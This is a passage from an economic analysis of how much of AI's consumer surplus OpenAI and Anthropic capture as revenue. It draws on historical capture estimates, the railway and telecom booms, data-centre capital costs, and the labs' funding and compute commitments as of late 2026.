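| $172 billion | $7 billion: American subscribers according to the survey | 25 |
| $172 billion | $42 billion: OpenAI and Anthropic, all customers, first quarter of 2026 times four | 4 |
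| $183 billion | $108 billion: OpenAI and Anthropic, all customers, third quarter of 2026 times four | 1.7 |

The ratio that best matches the surplus estimate is therefore between 25 and 120. If the survey is right, Americans who use AI get at least 25 times as much value beyond the price as they pay for their subscriptions. If the surplus could be anywhere from $100 billion to $250 billion, the range widens to roughly 14 to 180. Even the low end is higher than the published ratio, so the original claim was too modest for American consumers. The ratio doesn't measure how much more the labs could charge, because the surplus is based on willingness to accept.

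Some of the surplus also comes from using AI at work, where an employer may be paying for it. A stricter comparison would exclude that part of the surplus or include what employers pay, and either change would lower the ratio.

The gap is also large in a rough comparison using worldwide revenue. Consumers accounted for at most about $8.6 billion of the two labs' third-quarter revenue, counting all of Anthropic's subscriptions, including those that businesses buy. At that rate, consumers worldwide pay the two labs at most about $34 billion a year, less than a fifth of the surplus of American users alone.

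The ratio of 1.7 compares the surplus of American consumers alone with revenue that also comes from businesses and foreign customers. The full ratio of value to revenue must therefore be higher, but how much higher is unknown without an estimate of the gains to businesses and people in other countries. American consumers still pay the labs very little, and the new revenue comes mainly from businesses, so the ratio does not show that the labs have begun to capture most of the value that consumers get.

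The ratio of 1.7 does show how out of date the revenue figure in the original comparison is. In the first quarter of 2026, which included the March survey, OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking in about three times the Gartner figure. Their combined revenue then grew about 2.6-fold in two quarters, while the surplus estimate rose by 6%. With OpenAI at $50 billion and Anthropic at $80 billion, which is Sacra's estimate for the end of October, the ratio falls to 1.4.

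Consumers bring in little revenue, but total revenue is substantial. Whether it is enough depends on costs. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products in the same markets, yet OpenAI spends more than twice its revenue while Anthropic roughly breaks even. The size of the gap between the value they create and the revenue they earn can't explain that difference. If OpenAI had earned Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter with no increase in its own costs, it would still have lost about $4 billion.

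Neither company had an operating profit in that quarter, so by this measure the capture share of both was below zero.

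## What inventors and investors kept of the value of earlier technologies

Innovators have usually kept very little of what their inventions are worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that they captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Later authors often round the figure to 3%. Collis, for example, puts the split at 97% for consumers and 3% for firms.

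### How Nordhaus arrived at 2.2%

When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it either lowers its price, which benefits customers, or keeps its price the same and earns more profit. Nordhaus therefore looks at how prices and profits respond when productivity improves. He counts only profits above the normal return on investment and risk, which he calls Schumpeterian profits. A company that recovers its research costs and pays its investors an ordinary return earns no Schumpeterian profits.

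In his model, these profits depend on how fast innovation raises productivity, how much of the gain the innovator keeps at first, and how quickly that advantage fades. As a share of sales, they are roughly

productivity growth × initial capture ÷ yearly decay

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, gives an example in which productivity grows 2% a year and innovators at first capture 50% of the gains, a share that then decays by 10% a year. Under the formula, Schumpeterian profits, the profits from innovation, are 10% of sales. (The summary gives this figure as 2%, but only 10% fits its next step.) If the economy's capital is worth twice its yearly output and earns 10%, half of all the return on capital would come from innovation.

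Corporate profits have been too low for innovators to have kept a large share of the value they created. American non-financial corporations earned an average of 5.9% after tax over the previous 40 years, very close to their cost of capital. Nordhaus estimates that Schumpeterian profits, the above-normal returns from innovation, were only 0.19% of the value of capital per year. He estimates that innovators initially capture 7% of the value of an innovation, and that this share falls by 20% a year as patents expire, rivals copy the invention and better products arrive.

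Suppose an invention saves the economy $100 every year from now on. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the eleventh, while everyone else's gain rises towards the full $100. To compare the two streams, future sums have to be discounted, since a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today:

innovator's share = initial capture × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + decay)

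At a discount rate of 9%, the innovator's share is 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or 2.2%. At 5%, it would be 1.4%. If the innovator's advantage didn't fade, the share would be the full 7%, so at the 9% rate the fading costs the innovator about two-thirds of what it could have kept.

### One average for many industries

The 2.2% is an average across industries that differ widely in how much of the gain they can keep. Nobody can own the knowledge behind weather forecasting, so improvements there reach the public almost entirely through lower prices. A drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of the gain. The average could be 2.2% even if some industries keep 30% and many keep almost nothing, so it can't show which kind AI will be.

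Nordhaus nevertheless applied his estimate to computers, software and telecommunications, then known as the New Economy. He assumed that these industries made up 5% of output and that their productivity growth rose from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If the companies could keep 90% of the resulting surplus, their value should have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Under his own estimates of capture and decay, it should have risen by only $400 billion. He suggested that investors may have paid too much because they overestimated how much of the benefit the companies could keep.

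He was right about many of those companies. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google each later became worth more than $1 trillion, partly because of products that didn't exist in 2000. An investor who had applied the average to every technology company would have missed these three.

### Why private companies may invent too little

If inventors keep only a small part of the benefit, they may not do research whose value to society would exceed its cost. Arrow (1962) gave the classic version of this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He treats invention as the production of information, which is expensive to discover and cheap to pass on.

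The problem arises even when inventors can charge everyone who uses their work. Suppose translation agencies spend $60 to translate a page, and competition keeps the price at $60. At a price of p dollars, clients order 100 − p pages a day. An inventor finds a way to translate a page for $10 and charges agencies a royalty to use it. The most profitable royalty is $45 a page, which brings the price down to $55.

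| | Inventor's income per day | Clients' gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty of $45 | $2,025 | about $213 |
| No royalty | $0 | $3,250 |

The method would be worth $3,250 a day to society if it were free to use, but the inventor can earn at most $2,025, so no private inventor would pay for research that cost the equivalent of $2,500 a day. If the invention had cut the cost only to $50, the inventor could have charged a royalty of $10, kept the price at $60 and taken the whole saving. Arrow tentatively concludes that markets are biased against major inventions in particular.

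In practice, inventors can't collect royalties from everyone who uses their discoveries. Arrow gives the example of discovering that a certain metal resists high heat. Researchers who then test related metals are using the discovery, but no workable patent law could make them all pay. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. And buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main use is in further research.

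Risk discourages invention too. Arrow thought the best private remedy was a large corporation with many projects, each small compared with the company's revenue, so that successes pay for failures. Google fits this description better than OpenAI, which spends more than twice its revenue.

### Why they may invent too much

Competition can also push spending on research above what is good for society. Suppose a million people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot that costs $5 a month per person to run. A rival builds one that is worth $3 a month more to each of them, charges the same price and wins them all. Users gain $3 million a month, while the rival takes over the $15 million a month that the first company was earning before development costs. Economists call this business stealing. The rival could profitably spend $10 million a month on development, even though users gain only $3 million.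 Companies can also waste money by duplicating each other's research.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used data on American firms to separate the benefit that a firm's research brings to others working on similar technology from the harm it does to competitors selling similar products, and to find out which is larger. Firms may spend more on research because their industry is doing well, so the economists used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of the research itself.

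The benefits to others clearly outweighed the harm. Society's return on research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns on additional research had risen from about three to about four. A review of 32 papers, Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), also concludes that social returns significantly exceed private ones. On average, then, companies do too little research. They could still do too much in some races, particularly where several labs with similar products compete for the same customers.

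A ratio of four suggests that companies get about a quarter of the return, more than ten times Nordhaus's 2.2%. The two results don't really conflict, because the quarter includes the ordinary return that investors require, which Nordhaus leaves out. Studies of firms also miss benefits that are distant or arrive much later.

### What society gets for a dollar of research

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing these benefits from firm to firm by looking at the whole economy. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then carries on exactly as before. It saves that year's research spending, about 2.7% of GDP. But every later advance arrives a year late, so income per person is about 1.8% lower in every future year than it would have been. The benefit per dollar is

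(growth ÷ discount rate) ÷ research spending as a share of GDP

At a 5% discount rate, this is (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027, or $13.30. The costs already include failed projects and duplicated work, and one company's gain at another's expense cancels out in GDP.

The calculation generously credits research with all growth. Jones and Summers find that a 20-year delay before the benefits arrive would reduce the $13.30 to $4.90. Counting the cost of the machines and buildings needed to put new ideas to use gives between $4 and $5.30. But GDP leaves out most gains in health and understates improvements in products, which lowers the estimate. Jones and Summers give about $5 as a conservative estimate and consider $10 or even $20 possible.

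To recover a dollar of research spending, a company has to collect 20% of the benefits if that dollar creates $5 of them, or 7.5% if it creates $13.30. Most of what companies collect therefore covers their costs, and Nordhaus's 2.2% is what they earn beyond that. Governments pay for some research and don't need to recover the money. Innovators as a group could let the public keep the great majority of the value and still give their investors a normal return.

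These are averages over all research, and the next dollar spent could return less if good ideas are getting harder to find. Jones and Summers think returns on additional research are also high, partly because nobody can predict well which projects will succeed. They don't estimate the return on AI research, and an investor could not work out what a lab's shares are worth from a high social return alone.

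### British railways

Investment booms show how far the fortunes of users and investors can diverge. The British economy had several in the 19th century, and Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, compares their size with the American economy of around 2012:

| Boom | Equivalent for the United States | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1820s: mostly Latin American mines and loans | $1.5 trillion | Almost everything lost |
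| Mid-1830s: mostly railways | $2 trillion | More than government bonds paid |
| 1844 to 1849: railways | $4 trillion to $5 trillion | Heavy losses |

In the 1840s, most of the money for railways came from individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. They typically paid a small deposit on each share, perhaps £1 of a £20 price, and had to pay the rest when the company called for it. Share prices peaked in mid-1845 and fell fairly steadily for about four years. Spending on railways kept rising until 1847, when it was about three-quarters of the national budget. In early 1850, when shares were at their lowest, spending was still far above its 1845 level. Investors kept paying for railways long after share prices began to fall, much as labs must keep honouring their compute commitments.

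Parliament had approved about 8,000 miles of new line, but companies had built only about 4,000 by the early 1850s. The railways cost more to build and run, and were used by fewer people, than expected. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investors could have seen from reliable figures at the time that demand would be too low. Other economic historians disagree and think share prices reflected dividends and growth prospects throughout.

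In 1845 Britain had 2,000 miles of railway, and many people expected it to need 20,000 to 30,000. They were about right, but the network did not reach roughly 20,000 miles until around 1920. Someone who bought shares in 1845 could be right about the technology and still be ruined by investing too early.

Large-scale railway building returned in the 1860s, with a boom that added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022). This time, companies raised the money with opaque accounts and complicated financial products.

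Leunig (2006), in *Time is money*, estimates that in 1912 railways in England and Wales saved passengers time and fares worth 14% of national income, compared with making the same journeys by coach or on foot. Most of the saving was time. The consumer surplus was smaller, 6% of national income, because people would not have made many of those journeys without trains. By 1912 passengers were using the whole network, so only part of this gain came from lines built in the 1840s.

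The boom of the 1830s is a counterexample. Its shares also collapsed early on, but Odlyzko (2010) points out in *This time is different* that investors who held them until 1843 or 1844 did well. Both booms financed the same technology in the same country about ten years apart, and passengers benefited from both. The value to users was therefore a poor guide to whether investors would make money. Returns depended more on how much companies built, what it cost and how soon paying passengers arrived.

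### Telecoms and fibre around 2000

American telecommunications companies made a similar mistake about timing in the late 1990s. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest internet carriers, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, it would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. It was actually doubling roughly once a year, which is eightfold growth over the same period. Carriers laid fibre for the faster rate, and several built along the same routes.

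One company's fibre carries data as well as another's, so the price of long-distance capacity collapsed. WorldCom, worth around $180 billion at its peak, went bankrupt in 2002, and its shareholders lost everything. In 2006 Verizon bought what remained for about $8.5 billion. American carriers' capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003 and stayed below its peak for more than a decade.

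Most of the new fibre sat unused at first. Companies that bought it cheaply, including Google, later used it to carry video and other services that hardly existed when the carriers laid it. Households got faster and cheaper connections partly because the original investors had paid for the capacity and then lost it. Goolsbee and Klenow's estimate of several thousand dollars per user covers the whole internet, and fibre was one of many things that made the internet useful.

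### Chips and models age faster

Railways and fibre lasted long enough to be used even when demand came late. A railway line built ten years too early still had decades of use left, and *Railways as patient capital* notes that such long-lived assets are a poor fit for commercial lenders, who want their money back sooner. Fibre in the ground also lasts for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end.

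Companies typically write off AI chips, the largest cost of an AI data centre, over about five or six years. If new chips do twice as much work per dollar every two years, a chip that sits idle for four years is worth at most a quarter of its original price, even if it still works perfectly. Buildings and power connections last longer, so some of the investment would survive a bust, but a smaller share than with railways or fibre.

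The short life of chips also has an advantage for investors. Unused fibre kept prices low for years after the telecoms bust, but a surplus of chips would disappear sooner, so the labs that survived could raise their prices earlier. AI users would then be worse off than internet users were after 2002.

Anthropic showed no sign of idle capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when it was paying extra to get computing power at short notice. This differs from the telecoms boom, but a shortage in one quarter is weak evidence about demand several years later, when many of the labs' contracts will still be running.

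Models lose their commercial value even faster than chips. Suppose a lab keeps half of the value of a new model at first, far more than Nordhaus's 7%, but its share halves every six months as rivals catch up. If users benefit from the improvement permanently, the lab keeps only about 3% of the total value, by Nordhaus's method with a 9% discount rate. The lab can earn more by releasing another model, but it has to pay to develop it. A railway company that stopped building could keep selling tickets on its existing lines, whereas Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

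After a bust, the longest-lasting benefit to users might be the knowledge the investment had paid for. Other researchers could keep using published methods, and the open-weight models developers had released would remain available.

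## Whether the gap makes a funding pullback likely

The argument that money for frontier AI will run short has five steps:

1. Users receive most of the value of AI.
2. The labs' revenue does not cover the cost of developing frontier models.
3. Revenue will not catch up before the labs run short of capital.
4. Investors pay for expected profit, not for value to society.
5. Nobody else would step in to pay.

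If all five claims hold, funding falls. The claim about users is largely true for households, but it barely supports the conclusion, because a lab that keeps a small share of a very large value can still cover its costs. The argument depends on how fast revenue grows compared with costs, and on how long the labs can last until revenue covers costs. On both points, the evidence from late 2026 looks much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

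### Two readings of the same surplus

Investors can draw opposite conclusions from the surplus of American users, estimated at $172 billion a year as of March 2026. One is that revenue has room to grow, because customers would pay more. The other is that something may already be stopping the labs from charging for this value. If that is competition, better models will increase the surplus but bring the labs little extra money.

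The size of the surplus fits both readings, so a better test is whether customers spend more as the models improve. Households have so far behaved as the pessimist expects, since their subscriptions became cheaper in 2026 while the models got better. Businesses look more like the optimist's customers. Those that were buying from Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, though some may still be experimenting.

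A funding pullback would weaken one of its own causes. Prices stay low because several well-funded labs compete. If investors abandoned the weakest labs, the survivors could charge more, and part of the users' surplus would become revenue. Open-weight models would still hold prices down, but only as long as somebody paid to develop new ones.

Even for the optimist, the surplus is at most a ceiling on what the labs could add to their revenue. For American users in March 2026, the amounts they could collect in a year look like this:

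| Who pays | Revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Current subscribers | $1.4 billion to $7 billion |
| Everyone who would refuse $20 a month to give up AI, at $20 a month | $12 billion |
| The 12% of users who refused $500 a month, at $500 a month | $83 billion |
| Every user, each at their own maximum | $172 billion |

A lab would need a monopoly to charge $500 a month, and it would still collect less than half of the $172 billion surplus. Even if it knew the most each person would pay and charged them that, it would not collect the full amount, because the $172 billion measures what people would demand to give up AI, and they would pay less than that to keep it.

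### What the data centres have to earn

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of this pays for data centres that the companies rent to AI labs or use for their own models.

To break even, the owner of a data centre has to recover the purchase price before the equipment wears out, earn the return that its investors require, and pay the running costs. The calculation works like a mortgage payment:

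revenue needed per year = K × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n] + running costs

K is the capital outlay, r is the required yearly return, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. If chips cost $1 billion, last six years and have to return 10% a year, the owner needs to earn about $230 million a year from them on top of running costs.

About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went into data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose that all four companies divide their spending in this way, that a data centre lasts 20 years, and that electricity, staff and repairs cost 5% of the outlay each year. With a total outlay of $730 billion, the result depends on how long the servers last and what return investors want:

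| Life of servers | Required return | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5% | $150 billion |
| 6 years | 10% | $175 billion |
| 6 years | 15% | $203 billion |
| 4 years | 10% | $216 billion |
| 4 years | 15% | $244 billion |

To earn a 10% return over a six-year life, this one year's spending needs to bring in $175 billion of revenue annually. That is about as much as the entire estimated surplus of American users, so household subscriptions can't come close to paying for it. The money has to come mainly from businesses, advertisers and customers in other countries.

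The companies plan to spend more in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald's own guess is that the combined total will probably be $1 trillion. At that level, the 2027 spending would raise the annual requirement by $240 billion, to about $415 billion. If the companies then kept spending $1 trillion a year, the requirement would reach $1.4 trillion by the time the first year's servers wore out.

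Not all of this has to come from AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capital spending in the third quarter. Google and Meta also use AI to improve search and advertising, which already make money. But the calculation covers only four companies and leaves out what the labs spend on staff.

Demand for the new capacity is strong so far. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeds supply. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

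However, the labs are among the largest buyers of this capacity, and they pay for some of it with investors' money, so cloud revenue is weaker evidence than it looks. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, some of the demand that now seems to justify new data centres would disappear.

The same problem affects the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. This shows that companies were still spending heavily on AI, but not that their customers will pay enough to justify it. Nvidia has also invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). The company now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

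### Anthropic's commitments to 2045

OpenAI's revenue doesn't cover the cost of frontier development, but Anthropic's nearly does. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the company's stock-market filing. By the second quarter of 2026, this had fallen to 48 cents. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

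The improvement has since partly reversed. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents per dollar of its $17 billion revenue. Its bills will also rise steeply, because it has signed contracts for much more capacity than it uses today.

Early reports put these commitments at roughly $800 billion. The amended filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

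These contracts allow a simpler break-even calculation, since the prices already include the supplier's costs and profit. Anthropic's other costs, leaving out the charge for matching employees' donations, came to about a third of revenue in the third quarter. If that share stays the same, two-thirds of revenue is available for computing, and Anthropic needs $1.50 of revenue for every dollar it has committed:

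| Period | Commitments per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $106 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $176 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $45 billion |

The figures are averages, calculated on the assumption that the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments. The last row is the least useful, because Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before 2031. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power than it has reserved.

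Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $80 billion at the end of October. It would therefore have to average about a third more than that over the first year, and a little more than double that over the following three. These targets are not extreme for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, but growth at that pace can't continue for long, and Anthropic itself expects its growth to slow.

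If the company's revenue stopped growing, its cash would still last for years. At a constant $80 billion of revenue, it would spend about $17 billion more than it took in during the first year and $64 billion more in each year after that. It had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In November it went public in the largest share sale on record, with investors paying roughly $81 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). If nearly all of that money went to the company rather than to existing shareholders selling their shares, its cash would last until about autumn 2030. If revenue instead fell by half and stayed there, the cash would last until about summer 2029.

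These dates are rough. Payments could be concentrated in the early years, and a lab that had lost half its revenue would probably also be losing its best staff. But a company with three or four years of cash can wait out a bad year in the markets, which makes it harder to argue that capital will run short before revenue catches up.

Anthropic has also committed to buy far more from its suppliers than its customers have committed to buy from it. It must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so construction delays would postpone some payments. Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, Kahn reports. That is about 1% of what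 Anthropic has promised to its suppliers. The company has been offering customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would reduce the mismatch.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects growth to be higher about nine times out of ten. This is reassuring only if the company's forecasts are reliable, and Amodei also said that demand is hard to predict. Committing to too little capacity is also risky, because a lab that runs short loses customers to its rivals.

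### Whether revenue can catch up in time

OpenAI is less able than Anthropic to go without new funding. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If the $130 billion is mostly cash, it would last almost three years at that rate. If OpenAI used cash twice as fast, it would last less than a year and a half.

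OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion in November was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders told the Wall Street Journal that customers had not increased their spending. The two months without growth matter more than the missed target, which may have been too ambitious.

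Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue before, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure it will fall short. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

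Anyone who predicted a pullback in 2025 because revenue was too low would have badly underestimated revenue. But forecasters who underestimated 2026 revenue won't necessarily underestimate 2028 revenue, especially if they have since raised their estimates. Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and OpenAI's missed target fits that pattern. The labs base their compute contracts on their own forecasts, so a small error in those matters more than a large error by outsiders.

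### What investors are paying for

Shareholders and lenders don't get paid for a student's free use of ChatGPT, so they mostly care about profit rather than value to society. Anthropic itself is a partial exception because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. That rule binds Anthropic's directors, but people who buy its shares are free to care only about the return, and most probably do.

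The profit that matters to investors lies in the future. A simple formula relates the price of a company to what its owners expect:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate of profit)

Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion. In early December its shares traded 45% higher, which valued it at about $2.2 trillion. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 5% a year forever, Anthropic would need about $110 billion of annual profit to justify that price. That is more than its current revenue. Shareholders must therefore expect the company to become several times larger, or see a small chance that it becomes enormously profitable. A one-in-ten chance of being worth $20 trillion would by itself justify a price of $2 trillion.

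Investors already know that the labs capture little of the value their AI creates today, and they have still invested at very high prices. The gap can cause a pullback only if it changes their expectations, for example if they conclude that competition will always keep the labs from charging more.

Funding can also become scarcer without any bad news about AI. If shareholders require a return of 11% instead of 10%, the same expected profits are worth only $1.8 trillion by this formula, a drop of 17%. Interest rates rose during 2026, and by November the US government was paying nearly 5% to borrow for ten years. An investor who can get 5% with almost no risk will require a higher return from a company like Anthropic.

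Some investors also earn profits that don't appear in a lab's accounts. A cloud company that owns shares in a lab can earn money by selling it computing power, and Nvidia can do the same by selling chips to companies it invests in. These investors might keep funding a lab that never made a profit, as long as its revenue from customers eventually paid for what they sold it. If the lab could pay them only with the money they had invested, they would just be delaying their loss.

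### Who else could pay

The most likely alternative to outside investors is a parent company with other income. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose search business alone took in $63.4 billion in the third quarter. A lab like this never has to persuade a new investor that its models will be profitable, so a pullback would affect it differently than it would OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta and Microsoft also develop models with money from older businesses.

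The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, meaning the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year.

The parent companies now raise money in the same markets as everyone else. Alphabet announced in June that it would sell $80 billion of new shares, and Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). If those markets closed to AI companies, the parents would be affected too. Google also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, slightly more than Anthropic's total.

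But unlike an independent lab, the parents could stop borrowing and still spend a great deal. The four companies made more than $515 billion in capital investments in the first nine months of 2026 and still had some free cash flow over the latest 12 months, so their operations must generate well over $500 billion in cash a year. If they halved their capital spending, they could pay for all of it from that cash. As long as their other businesses stay healthy, a lack of money is very unlikely to end frontier development completely.

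That condition is less certain than it used to be. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that AI is drawing people away from search, the business that pays for Google's AI development.

A parent company's shareholders can also object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, losing about $500 billion in market value, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chief executives can ignore one such fall, but they will find it harder to keep increasing their spending if investors sell in response every quarter.

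Governments could also fund frontier models, as they already fund basic research, and some might do so for national security. In June 2026, however, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public wealth fund that would receive half of the shares of large AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Sanders's fund would give the public part of any future profit but would not necessarily give the labs any new money. Private investors would own less of each company, so they would pay less for new shares. Warren's tax would directly raise the labs' costs.

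Both senators belong to the side that takes control of Congress in January 2027, though neither proposal is law. For now, American politics seems more likely to make private funding harder to get than to replace it. A government might still rescue a large lab if its failure threatened banks or the wider economy. A rescue would mainly protect creditors and would come only after a pullback had begun.

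### When investors leave one lab

Investors can pull back from a single lab without abandoning frontier AI, and something like this was happening to OpenAI at the end of 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company wanted to raise at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, both lower than it had sought in September. Forlini reports that it was struggling to raise even that amount. It has postponed its stock-market listing until the first half of 2027.

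OpenAI's difficulty finding buyers may be mostly about price. A $1.25 trillion valuation is 25 times its annualized revenue. Anthropic's share price in early December valued it at about 27 times its revenue at the end of October. OpenAI was asking for a similar multiple, although its sales were flat and it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. It might have found buyers quickly at half the valuation.

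Anthropic raised money easily in the same weeks. It sold its shares for $83 each on a day when the main American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows, and the price still rose 17% by the evening. If the gap between value and revenue explained funding, both labs should have had trouble raising money, since their users get similar value.

If OpenAI had to shrink, many of its customers would move to other labs, whose revenue would rise. The computing power it had reserved would also become available, probably at lower prices. Total spending on frontier models might then fall by much less than OpenAI's budget.

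The harm could still spread through a lab's suppliers. When reports of OpenAI's flat revenue appeared on December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12%, and Nvidia's fell 8%. Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before, so the OpenAI reports were not the only reason for the falls. But companies that borrow to build data centres for a lab can fail if the lab stops paying.

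### When money becomes scarce for everyone

A pullback from the whole sector would mean less new money for labs and data centres. Falling share prices are an imperfect sign of a pullback, because a company neither gains nor loses cash when investors trade its existing shares. A lower price does reduce what the company raises when it next sells new shares.

Share prices fell sharply in November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 dropped 4.4% early in the month and the Nasdaq entered a correction (usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak) after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. Later in the month, the Nasdaq fell 10% in its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value. Croucher mentions high interest rates and the temporary resignation of Nvidia's chief executive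 among the causes. Prices rebounded the following Monday.

Spending plans hardly moved before the worst of these falls. The four large technology companies' guidance for 2026 was $720 billion to $745 billion in July and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. The companies' firm budgets for 2027 will show whether the November losses changed their plans. Railway builders in the 1840s also kept spending for years after their shares had peaked, so steady spending is weak evidence that funding is secure.

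Lenders were also supplying more money than ever. Large cloud companies and data centre developers sold almost $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). They accounted for about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide, and Amazon became the world's fourth-largest bond issuer. Broader measures give larger totals, including a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion described in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). None of these figures suggests that a sector-wide pullback had started.

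The growth of debt makes a future pullback more dangerous. A company can let shareholders wait ten years for profits, but it has to pay lenders interest from the start and repay or replace the loan on a fixed date. Lenders don't share in the profits if AI succeeds beyond expectations, so they care mainly about the chance of failure. Brill (2026), who manages corporate bonds at the investment company Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of the AI revolution.

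Some of this debt is hard to see. Investment firms were reportedly arranging a loan of about $36 billion to a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a blog post by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. The loan was meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, and it is unclear whether the deal went through. The lenders in such a deal depend on Anthropic's payments and on the resale value of chips that may be outdated when the lease ends.

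In May, the European Central Bank warned that private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, could spread losses through the financial system if AI earns less cash than expected, as Asia Business Daily's *ECB* reports. According to Croucher, the bank acknowledged in its November review that the large cloud companies' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations. It also cited forecasts that capital spending by the largest American technology companies will total about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

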